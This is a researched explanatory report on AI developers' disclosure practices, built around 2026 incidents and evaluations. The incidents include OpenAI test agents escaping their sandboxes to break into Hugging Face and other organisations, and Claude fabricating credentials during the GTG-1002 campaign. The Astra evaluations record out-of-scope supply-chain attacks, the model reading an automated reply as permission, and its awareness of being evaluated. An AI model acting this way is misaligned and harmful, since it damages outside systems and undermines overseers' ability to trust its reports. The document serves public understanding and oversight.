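# What AI developers disclose about dangerous models and incidents, and how outsiders bring the rest to light

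## What developers disclose about danger and incidents, and to whom

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities and usually hold the fullest records of what the models do during testing and training. For this information, customers, governments and the people whose systems a model has broken into rely largely on what the developer decides to tell them. An incident is an event in which a model acted outside its authorised limits and reached or harmed people or systems.

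Disclosure of incidents became a public question between July and September 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, and that it did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said the models were its own and had been taking an internal test of hacking ability. Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins during tests of their models, and Google confirmed its own on 18 September. Irregular, the outside firm behind those tests, had told the developers in late July, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. On 4 September independent researchers described roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI agents had made on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI conceded the next day that it had not publicly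 disclosed the episode, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 10 September the Australian government learned from an e-mail to a public mailbox that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal in June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

Many of these events happened during testing and training, where models work as agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own over many steps, using software tools such as a web browser. In a cyber evaluation, the agent tries to find and exploit software flaws. Developers often switch off its usual refusals to learn the most it could do. The agent should work inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that separates it from other systems and the internet. Sandboxes often have some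 opening because agents can do little without installing software. The sandbox in OpenAI's July test let models fetch software packages through an internal service. Irregular's test environment had a far larger opening, a live internet connection. Bloomberg reported in *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed an error in setting up the isolation guards.

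Training is another source of trouble. In a reinforcement learning run, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, a scoring program grades the attempts, and the training shifts the model towards whatever scored well, which can include cheating. No person reads every attempt. When OpenAI went back over its stored records after July, it had around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) to review and expected this to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*.

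### Channels, readers and checks

The most visible channel is the launch post, which announces a new model to customers, journalists and investors. The developer writes it and chooses which figures to include, and no outsider has to approve it. Government institutes can check some of the claims about what the model can do. OpenAI describes a partnership in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates its models in cyber, chemical-biological and other national-security fields.

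A system card, in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards at release, has a smaller and more expert readership. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), for example, opens with what the product can do, such as operating a remote browser and running code with limited network access, before it turns to safeguards. Outside testers contribute to some cards, but the developer writes and edits them. Because cards accompany releases, no one would expect one for an internal prototype never meant for the public, which is the kind of model that OpenAI says did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

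After something goes wrong, the developer or the victim may publish an incident post. Security staff read it to find out whether they are exposed, and journalists read it for the story. The best check on such a post is another party's own records. Hugging Face, for example, had a log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion and could compare OpenAI's statements with it. A weaker check is a commissioned review, in which outside reviewers agree the scope and their access with the developer. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, reviewed the Hugging Face case, and OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. METR says it takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they meter use. Reviewers can also tell readers how much the developer made them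 leave out. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, METR stated that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so.

Private notifications go to affected parties, the outside people or organisations whose systems, data or work an incident touched. Usually only the recipient can check a notification's claims, by looking at its own logs. Mint reported that by October OpenAI had informed more than a hundred organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that the affected organisations decide whether OpenAI names them, so the public knows of many of these notifications only through the total.

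Authorities can demand more than developers volunteer. Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement, and Spain's data protection agency is investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly accessed personal data, according to Townsend (2026) in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to report a timeline, the affected parties and a root cause within 2 to 15 days of a serious incident, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that these deadlines do not fit an event like the wiki case.

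What an authority plans to do with incident reports affects what companies tell it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine safety-critical industries, from aviation to pesticides, and found few systems that try both to learn from accidents and to hold someone accountable. A company that expects a fine has little reason to volunteer its mistakes. There is also disagreement about what companies should report. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of AI developers, wants any scheme to distinguish reportable incidents from milder ones and from precursor events. If an agent leaves its sandbox but stays within the developer's own network, that is a near miss, and so an incident, under Wei and Heim's definition, but under the Forum's approach the developer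 might never report it outside the company.

Securities filings reach investors and the regulator. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public files an S-1, a registration document whose risk factors list what could harm the company and its investors. Securities and Exchange Commission staff review it, and investors can sue if material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would think important, are false or missing. Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, look to cybersecurity for lessons on how this standard might work for AI incidents. Because the standard is financial, though, a break-in that matters a great deal to the owner of a small website may not count as material.

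### Four situations that look alike

Selective disclosure means publishing some of what a developer knows about a model or incident while withholding, delaying or playing down other material parts. The term covers only what the developer knew, and it applies whether or not the developer had a good reason. Outsiders may be unable to tell for months whether a developer missed an event or hid it.

The developer may not have detected the event. OpenAI did not identify the June break-in in Australia until August, during the retrospective review that followed the Hugging Face incident. Records could confirm such an account by showing whether a monitoring alert went off in June, whether anyone opened a ticket, and when an employee first searched the relevant logs. If they support the company's account, the complaint against it is poor monitoring, which may still be serious.

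Staff sometimes detect an event without seeing what it means. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, responders traced the activity to agents in a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this period as one of missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The key question is how far up the company the knowledge travelled. OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Escalation records and interviews with the responders could confirm or refute this. The METR and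 Redwood review would not have settled it, because the period it covered began ten days after the alert.

Showing that a developer knew and delayed requires the date of an internal finding and the date of the message that went out. In the Australian case the company has given both, August and September, and Lehane has said that it should have been "a lot faster". For Google, Irregular supplied the earlier date, which establishes a gap of about seven weeks but not the reason for it. In the wiki case, Gizmodo recounts that Reuters cited two anonymous people who said OpenAI had learned of the episode weeks before the researchers published. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said it could not respond earlier because Reuters and the researchers had declined to show it the findings. Neither statement gives the date when the company first knew, which a dated internal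 message would establish.

A developer can also publish promptly and say too little. OpenAI's post of 21 July described its findings as preliminary and credited its security team with discovering the activity, but the June alert appears only in the August report. Perhaps nobody had yet connected the alert to the activity, or perhaps somebody had and the post left it out. To find out, one would have to compare the post with its drafts and with what investigators had written down by that day. A later correction is by itself weak evidence that the original post was softened. In an update dated 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the failure would have been to change the claims silently.

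Outsiders rarely hold evidence of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR has urged developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the investigation. Otherwise the evidence has to come from affected parties, employees and contractors, who may not provide it. In early August, a spokesperson for Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later.

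### Five dates

Much of the confusion goes away if one keeps five dates apart. Occurrence is the day, or run of days, on which the model acted. Detection is when someone at the developer or the affected party first noticed. Attribution is when investigators established which developer's model had done it. Notification is when the developer privately told an affected party or an authority, and publication is when an account became public, from whatever source. An invented case, in which an agent under test copies files from a weather service, might run like this:

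- 3 March: the agent leaves its sandbox and copies the files (occurrence).
- 20 March: an administrator at the weather service notices a strange download (detection).
- 2 April: the developer, going through old logs, finds that its agent did it (attribution).
- 5 April: the developer writes to the weather service (notification).
- 30 April: the developer posts an account on its website (publication).

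The first and last dates are 58 days apart. For 30 of those days the developer did not know what its agent had done, so it has to explain only the other 28.

Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. That figure combines the time before anyone noticed an incident with the time someone knew about it but had not disclosed it. The ledger also excludes incidents that never became public. Manifold's findings on what was disclosed reflect worse on the companies, since only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause and 12% with the exact model and version.

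The dates can fall in a different order. Hugging Face, for example, published four days before anyone attributed its break-in to OpenAI. Companies also don't always make clear which date they mean. Lahav told Bloomberg that Irregular's fault "was solved during the same day where everything happened", which could mean the day in May when Google's model broke into three companies' systems or the later day when Irregular found out. None of the five dates records when a company understood how serious an event was, which is what one most wants to know about the June alert.

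### Reasons to withhold

Developers can sometimes protect people by withholding information. If an agent escapes through an unknown flaw in widely used software, publishing the flaw before the maker has fixed it exposes every other user to attack. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports flaws to vendors and open-source maintainers. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package service in OpenAI's test environment, about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had found. The case for keeping a flaw secret weakens once users have installed a patch, and it doesn't justify hiding the fact that a model broke in.

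Details of how an attack worked can help other attackers even after a patch exists, because many organisations are slow to install it. That is a good reason to leave out working code and stolen credentials, but not the name of the model, which Manifold found missing or inexact in most cases. However, the 2024 paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that to improve safety measures, developers and governments need to understand in detail how they fail. A full report to an authority and a shorter public one would partly address both concerns.

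Developers can more easily extend a delay in disclosure when the reason is an unfinished investigation. Early accounts can be wrong, and a developer that names the wrong cause may send defenders looking in the wrong place. Lehane says that some governments want a deep analysis first and others want to hear at once. But Hugging Face published within days of the intrusion and said what it had not established, including whether the agents had reached customer data.

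Affected parties also have a claim to privacy. A company may not want its customers to learn of a break-in from someone else's blog, and OpenAI's technical report refers to one such company only as "Organization 1". This can justify leaving a name out of a public post, but hardly justifies failing to tell the organisation itself. Leaving out the name also makes the developer's account harder to check, because outsiders can't ask the organisation what happened.

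On 16 September, OpenAI announced a voluntary disclosure procedure that includes several of these reasons. It also disclosed six incidents for the first time, the earliest from the previous October. Any employee may flag a case. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready to disclose within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin report no deadline, and legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can hold back details further. The company may issue an initial notice in the meantime, and employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can take it to senior leadership. Before the details came out, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas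 Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. The slow track supports his view to some extent, since a break-in at an outside organisation would go on it.

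## How model launches publicise dangerous capabilities

Developers tend to choose the day they announce that a model can break into an outside organisation, and to publish figures with the announcement, while news of an actual break-in may stay on OpenAI's slow track for weeks. In three announcements between November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the public that their models could do serious damage, and outsiders have since checked parts of those claims.

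### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and deceived the model, so this was misuse, unlike the later cases in which agents strayed out of a test. Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September and over the next ten days worked out its extent, banned accounts and notified those affected "as appropriate". It published its 13-page account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about two months after it first noticed the operation.

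Anthropic claimed that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the attack by itself. The human operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did most of the work of breaking into the networks and sorting what it found, while the operators approved the main steps. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack that an AI had carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

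Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, but it did not define the unit of effort. The unit is probably not working time. In one worked example, Claude spends one to four hours on a series of tasks and the human operator spends two to ten minutes; in another, Claude spends two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. People therefore supplied between about 1% and 14% of the time in these examples, whereas Anthropic puts their share of the total effort at 10 to 20%. The examples may not be typical, and the estimate may be fair by some other measure, but outsiders can't recompute it.

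Anthropic also admitted that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check everything carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. However, they probably could not have done much careful checking in two to ten minutes.

In a shorter summary meant for the widest readership, Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, which exaggerated the speed perhaps a thousandfold. The next day it rightly changed this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second, and noted the correction at the foot of the page.

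Security researchers objected mostly to what Anthropic had left out. Its report had no indicators of compromise, which threat reports commonly include. These are traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. CyberScoop quoted the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who wrote that the techniques were all off the shelf, that detections for them already existed, and that the report held no intelligence anyone could act on. Others called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). That accusation goes too far on this evidence, because Anthropic said it had informed authorities and industry partners, who could have contradicted a false account.

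Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This answers part of the complaint, but an organisation without such an agreement still could not search its own logs for GTG-1002 unless Anthropic had already identified it as a victim. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, shared some of the concerns about transparency but gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks at all.

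Beaumont and Anthropic largely agree about the techniques the attackers used. Anthropic wrote that they relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but it drew the opposite lesson from Beaumont's, that if common tools and an AI model are enough, less skilled groups can do the same. Whether this is a new danger depends on the defender. Defenders who already detect the tools have little to change, but those who were safe mainly because attackers were short of staff have more to worry about.

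### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, the company described the model as exceptionally good at finding software flaws that people had overlooked. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* recounts that Anthropic also suggested the model was too dangerous for public release. Instead of putting it on general sale, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI labs and companies.

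These terms made the claims difficult to check, since most people who might have doubted them could not use the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did have early access, however. It had been running cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out.

One of AISI's two kinds of test was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed more than 85% of the easier "apprentice" challenges, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that several rival models scored about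 as well on these.

Mythos Preview made the clearer advance in the second kind of test, a simulation called The Last Ones in which the model attacks a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

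With only ten attempts, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also explained that its network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. Testers had explicitly told the model to attack and had given it network access. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but could not say for sure whether well-defended ones were at risk. Results were still improving at the limit of the computing budget, however, so the test may have understated what the model could do.

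About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three, though that rise could easily be luck. The newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first Mythos result within weeks of the launch. This limits how long Anthropic's restrictions alone could keep others from getting the capability.

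AISI confirmed that the model was a real advance, but did not confirm everything Anthropic had said about it. AISI tested the model on a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses, while Anthropic's launch claims were largely about finding unknown flaws in real software, which it said numbered in the thousands. To verify that larger claim, someone would need to see the flaws, or at least a count from the software makers who received the reports.

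### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight days after its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. Sarah Gooding of the security vendor Socket writes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across hardened systems by itself, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction. She also describes the evidence that Astra met this threshold. Under expert supervision but with no research ideas from the experts, Astra broke through a browser's protections in 29 hours. The tested copy of the browser turned out to lack some of the public version's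 protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench. The benchmark supplies known flaws, however, and OpenAI warned that the model might have come across some of them in training. Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges set by the outside lab Irregular, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved a challenge at the hardest level.

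Besides describing Astra's dangers, OpenAI claimed that the model behaved better than Sol. The opening overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra better aligned, meaning more inclined to do what its developer intends, and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries". According to the launch announcement, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

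A test in the system card shows how OpenAI arrives at such results. OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark at the centre of the Hugging Face incident, and planted a second answer in the surrounding test equipment, where a well-behaved model should leave it alone. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden equipment in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time. OpenAI cautions that the absence of such attacks in this test does not establish that Astra would respect every real-world boundary. The card's change log shows that OpenAI expanded its discussion of such limits on 9 September, six days after the launch.

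AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation of a difficult cyber evaluation, in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real systems were within reach. AISI watched for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install, because models had recently attempted them against real projects, including in AISI's own tests. On 28 September it reported that Astra, with the classifiers that normally block cyber misuse switched off, had completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

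That ranking is the reverse of OpenAI's. Both can be right, because they are based on tests of different temptations. AISI's headline figure also counts only completed attacks, so a less capable model that tried and failed would look better behaved than it was. Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval even when it had recognised that the reply was probably automated.

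Another problem is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. If it attacked for that reason, AISI's result is weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's good results, since a model that detects a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

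OpenAI did publish an early form of AISI's finding. Well into its alignment chapter, the system card reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 simulated runs (about 12%) when the instructions left internet use open, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. The change log does not list this passage as a later addition, and nobody has explained how the 12% relates to the 29.2%. The passage does not compare Astra with Sol. This does not prove selective disclosure, because AISI was still running follow-up experiments on 3 September and OpenAI may not have had a comparison by then.

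OpenAI had the 60 runs but left them out of the seven-point overview, where it claimed better respect for authorised scope. Gooding says OpenAI also left the independent findings out of the launch announcement. The overview did include one unwelcome point, that people will find Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, but OpenAI omitted the bad news that bore most directly on its claim about scope.

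### Capability and harm in the same documents

Developers disclose more in some documents than in others about what a model can do and about people outside the company whom models have already harmed.

| Document | Capability | Known harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's full GTG-1002 report | Six phases of the campaign, worked examples with times, an 80–90% share of the work | Roughly 30 targets, "a handful" of intrusions; kinds of stolen data but no amounts, no victims' names |
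| Anthropic's public summary | The same share, plus an estimate of 4–6 human decisions per campaign | About 30 targets, success in "a small number of cases" |
| OpenAI's overview of the Astra card | The Critical level and what it means; comparisons with Sol | No mention of Hugging Face or any other break-in |
| OpenAI's alignment chapter in the same card | Rates by test, often with the number of runs | Hugging Face as the origin of several tests, with a reference to the technical report |

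Some of the imbalance has an innocent explanation. A system card describes a new model, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were earlier ones. OpenAI had also just published a long report on that case, so leaving it out of the overview concealed nothing. In Anthropic's case, the victims might not want to be named publicly.

Giving the number of successful intrusions would not have identified anyone, though. Anthropic had "validated" them, so it presumably knew how many there were, yet it described that number more vaguely than the AI's share of the work, which is much harder to measure. At the Astra launch on 3 September, OpenAI told customers how well its new model kept within its authorised scope, while the Australian government still did not know about the Medicare break-in that the company had identified in August.

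### Danger as advertising

Critics suspect that such warnings are a way to sell the product. Security teams want to buy the same abilities that make a model dangerous in an attacker's hands, and customers with no interest in hacking may still take "too dangerous to release" as a sign that the developer is ahead. Anthropic made the connection itself at the end of the GTG-1002 report, where it defended continuing to build such models on the grounds that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It added that its investigators had used Claude extensively on the case. OpenAI announced, together with Astra, a $1 billion commitment to subsidise defenders' access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, along with more than 35 partner products and services. The subsidy may well protect water utilities and community banks, but it also puts OpenAI's model into a great many organisations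 within six months.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a different accusation about GTG-1002. According to The Stack, he told a US senator alarmed by the report that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies already in the lead. LeCun worked for a competitor that would have been subject to those rules, so his claim should be judged on its evidence, and the quoted remark contains none about the attack itself.

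Outside tests are strong evidence against the claim that developers invent or inflate the danger. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted vulnerabilities, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had got through in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

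AISI itself listed limits to the result. The models had their safeguards off, no security staff responded, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released one has stricter safeguards. Still, the models did better than AISI, a government body with no product to sell, had expected.

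Restrictions also cost money. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, at least at first. OpenAI launched a version of Astra that would review and patch code but refused more advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack. OpenAI later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes that decision to the same kind of behaviour. A company seeking publicity might give up some sales for prestige, but withdrawing a finished model is an expensive way to get attention.

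Companies' own rules can also prompt these warnings. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even for internal use of a model like Astra, and it paused internal work that did not yet comply. After that, it could hardly have released the model without explaining why the model refuses so many requests. This is a decent defence of the warning, but a weaker defence of how OpenAI presented it. OpenAI wrote the framework and decides when a model has crossed a threshold. The outside testing is also voluntary, under agreements with the US and UK governments' institutes, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

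A narrower version of the charge still holds. Even when a warning is true and required by policy, the developer can write it so that readers remember the model's power and learn little about who was harmed. The independent checks don't correct for this, because nearly all of them concern capability. AISI can rerun an attack on a simulated network, but it can't learn from that how many of GTG-1002's 30 targets lost data. Anthropic is still the public's only source for that number.

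## How Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible

Hugging Face announced its own break-in, unlike the companies that GTG-1002 attacked. It published the announcement four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible, so the first public account came from the victim, and readers could compare it with OpenAI's later account.

### From the break-in to the admission

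In its August technical report, OpenAI dated the start of the incident to 8 July, when agents in its cyber evaluations got onto the open internet. Other agents had already done so in May. Hugging Face dated the earliest recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July, in a summary reprinted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That was still the evening of 8 July in California, so the two companies' dates may differ only by time zone. The last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

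The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, its co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026). Accounts that begin on 9 July include the first two days, when the agents were working outside Hugging Face, collecting leaked passwords and setting up a base on someone else's machine.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. Reuters' sources said the FBI knew about the break-in well before OpenAI noticed anything.

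Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on Thursday 16 July. It guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model tricked into dropping its refusals or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own models, with refusals reduced for a test. Hugging Face was closer to the truth when it wrote that the agent software seemed to be built on a security research tool.

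The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still attacking the company's own research network at the time. On Sunday 19 July a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity there, which they traced to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark. According to the technical report, nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face. The responders preserved the files that the agents had been storing in an account at the outside service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1".

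On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and that it had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack. OpenAI published its admission on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media of "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", as quoted in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

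OpenAI had given a shorter version of this account on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Working from the video of the talk, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The technical report is consistent with this and adds the supporting evidence. OpenAI judged that the replaced credentials showed only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident, and that the shared account and the server name made the case much stronger.

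The sources disagree about when the companies first made contact. Willison dates OpenAI's customer enquiry to 16 July, while OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July. Calcalist, relaying Reuters, wrote that the companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July, according to Wolf and three other people. The 17 July date is probably right, because OpenAI had three more weeks to check its written report. Wolf may have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's part in the break-in, since a customer asking about its data would hardly have stood out that week.

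### What each company could see

Hugging Face's server logs recorded the commands the agents ran, the files they read and the credentials they took. The company had also retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the outside machine they were using as a base. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and Hugging Face deciphered most of it. But it traced the attack to a machine that belonged to neither company. The logs did not identify the model, and Hugging Face could not tell from the name of an OpenAI server alone whether OpenAI was the source of the attack or another victim.

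OpenAI knew which models it was testing and what task it had given them. It also had the messages that the agents had been leaving for one another on its package server since May. On 10 July, an agent posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users there. OpenAI could not see Hugging Face's servers, so it could not see the damage to them.

In principle, OpenAI could have discovered the attack alone, from records on its own machines, while it was still going on, but Hugging Face needed help to identify the models. In practice it took both companies to identify them, because Hugging Face had studied its logs and nobody at OpenAI had yet made sense of the messages. The public disclosure wasn't necessary for this, since OpenAI would have called about the credentials anyway. But because of the disclosure, the break-in was already public when OpenAI learned of its role, and the company could decide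 only how to present its part.

OpenAI probably did not suspect its own agents when it made its enquiry on 17 July, so the enquiry is unlikely to have been a discreet way of finding out how much Hugging Face knew. If OpenAI had suspected them, it would have had good reason to stop the tests at once, but it let them run until agents had taken over part of its own cloud infrastructure two days later. Reuters' sources also described OpenAI as unaware that it was responsible.

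OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it learned it was responsible, and told the public the next day. The public disclosure came five days after Hugging Face's own and 12 days after the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the break-in. The median in Manifold's ledger is 70 days.

The stronger complaint is about the six days between the end of the intrusion and the alert. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, argued that if OpenAI really was unaware, its ability to monitor its agents is in doubt. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models are now capable in so many areas that people can lose track of any single area. That might explain why the models' abilities surprised OpenAI, but not why no one noticed for days what the models were doing.

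OpenAI's ignorance does not settle whether it is legally to blame. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from the lab. One reader of his blog replied that intent would be harder to prove against OpenAI, whose conduct looked more like recklessness.

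### The two first statements

Hugging Face wrote its statement three days after the intrusion ended, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI wrote its own statement one day after realizing it was responsible.

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | An autonomous agent system, model unknown | OpenAI's own models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger "pre-release model" |
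| Time of the attack | "Over a weekend", discovered earlier that week | No dates |
| Taken | A limited set of internal datasets and several credentials | Test solutions from Hugging Face's production database |
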